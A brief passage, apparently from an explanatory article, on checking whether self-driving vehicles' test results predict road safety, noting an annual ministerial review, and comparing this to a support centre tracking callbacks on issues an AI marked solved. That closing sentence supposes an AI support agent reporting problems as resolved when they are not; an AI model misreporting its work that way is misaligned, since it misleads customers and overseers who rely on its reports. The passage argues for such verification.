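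Somebody therefore has to judge which behaviours matter, how often a vehicle may fall short, and whether good behaviour in a test leads to fewer crashes. The government assumes that it does, but the Act also requires ministers to assess every year how the vehicles perform on the road. A support centre that relies on a pass mark could likewise check how often customers call back about a problem the AI had marked as solved.
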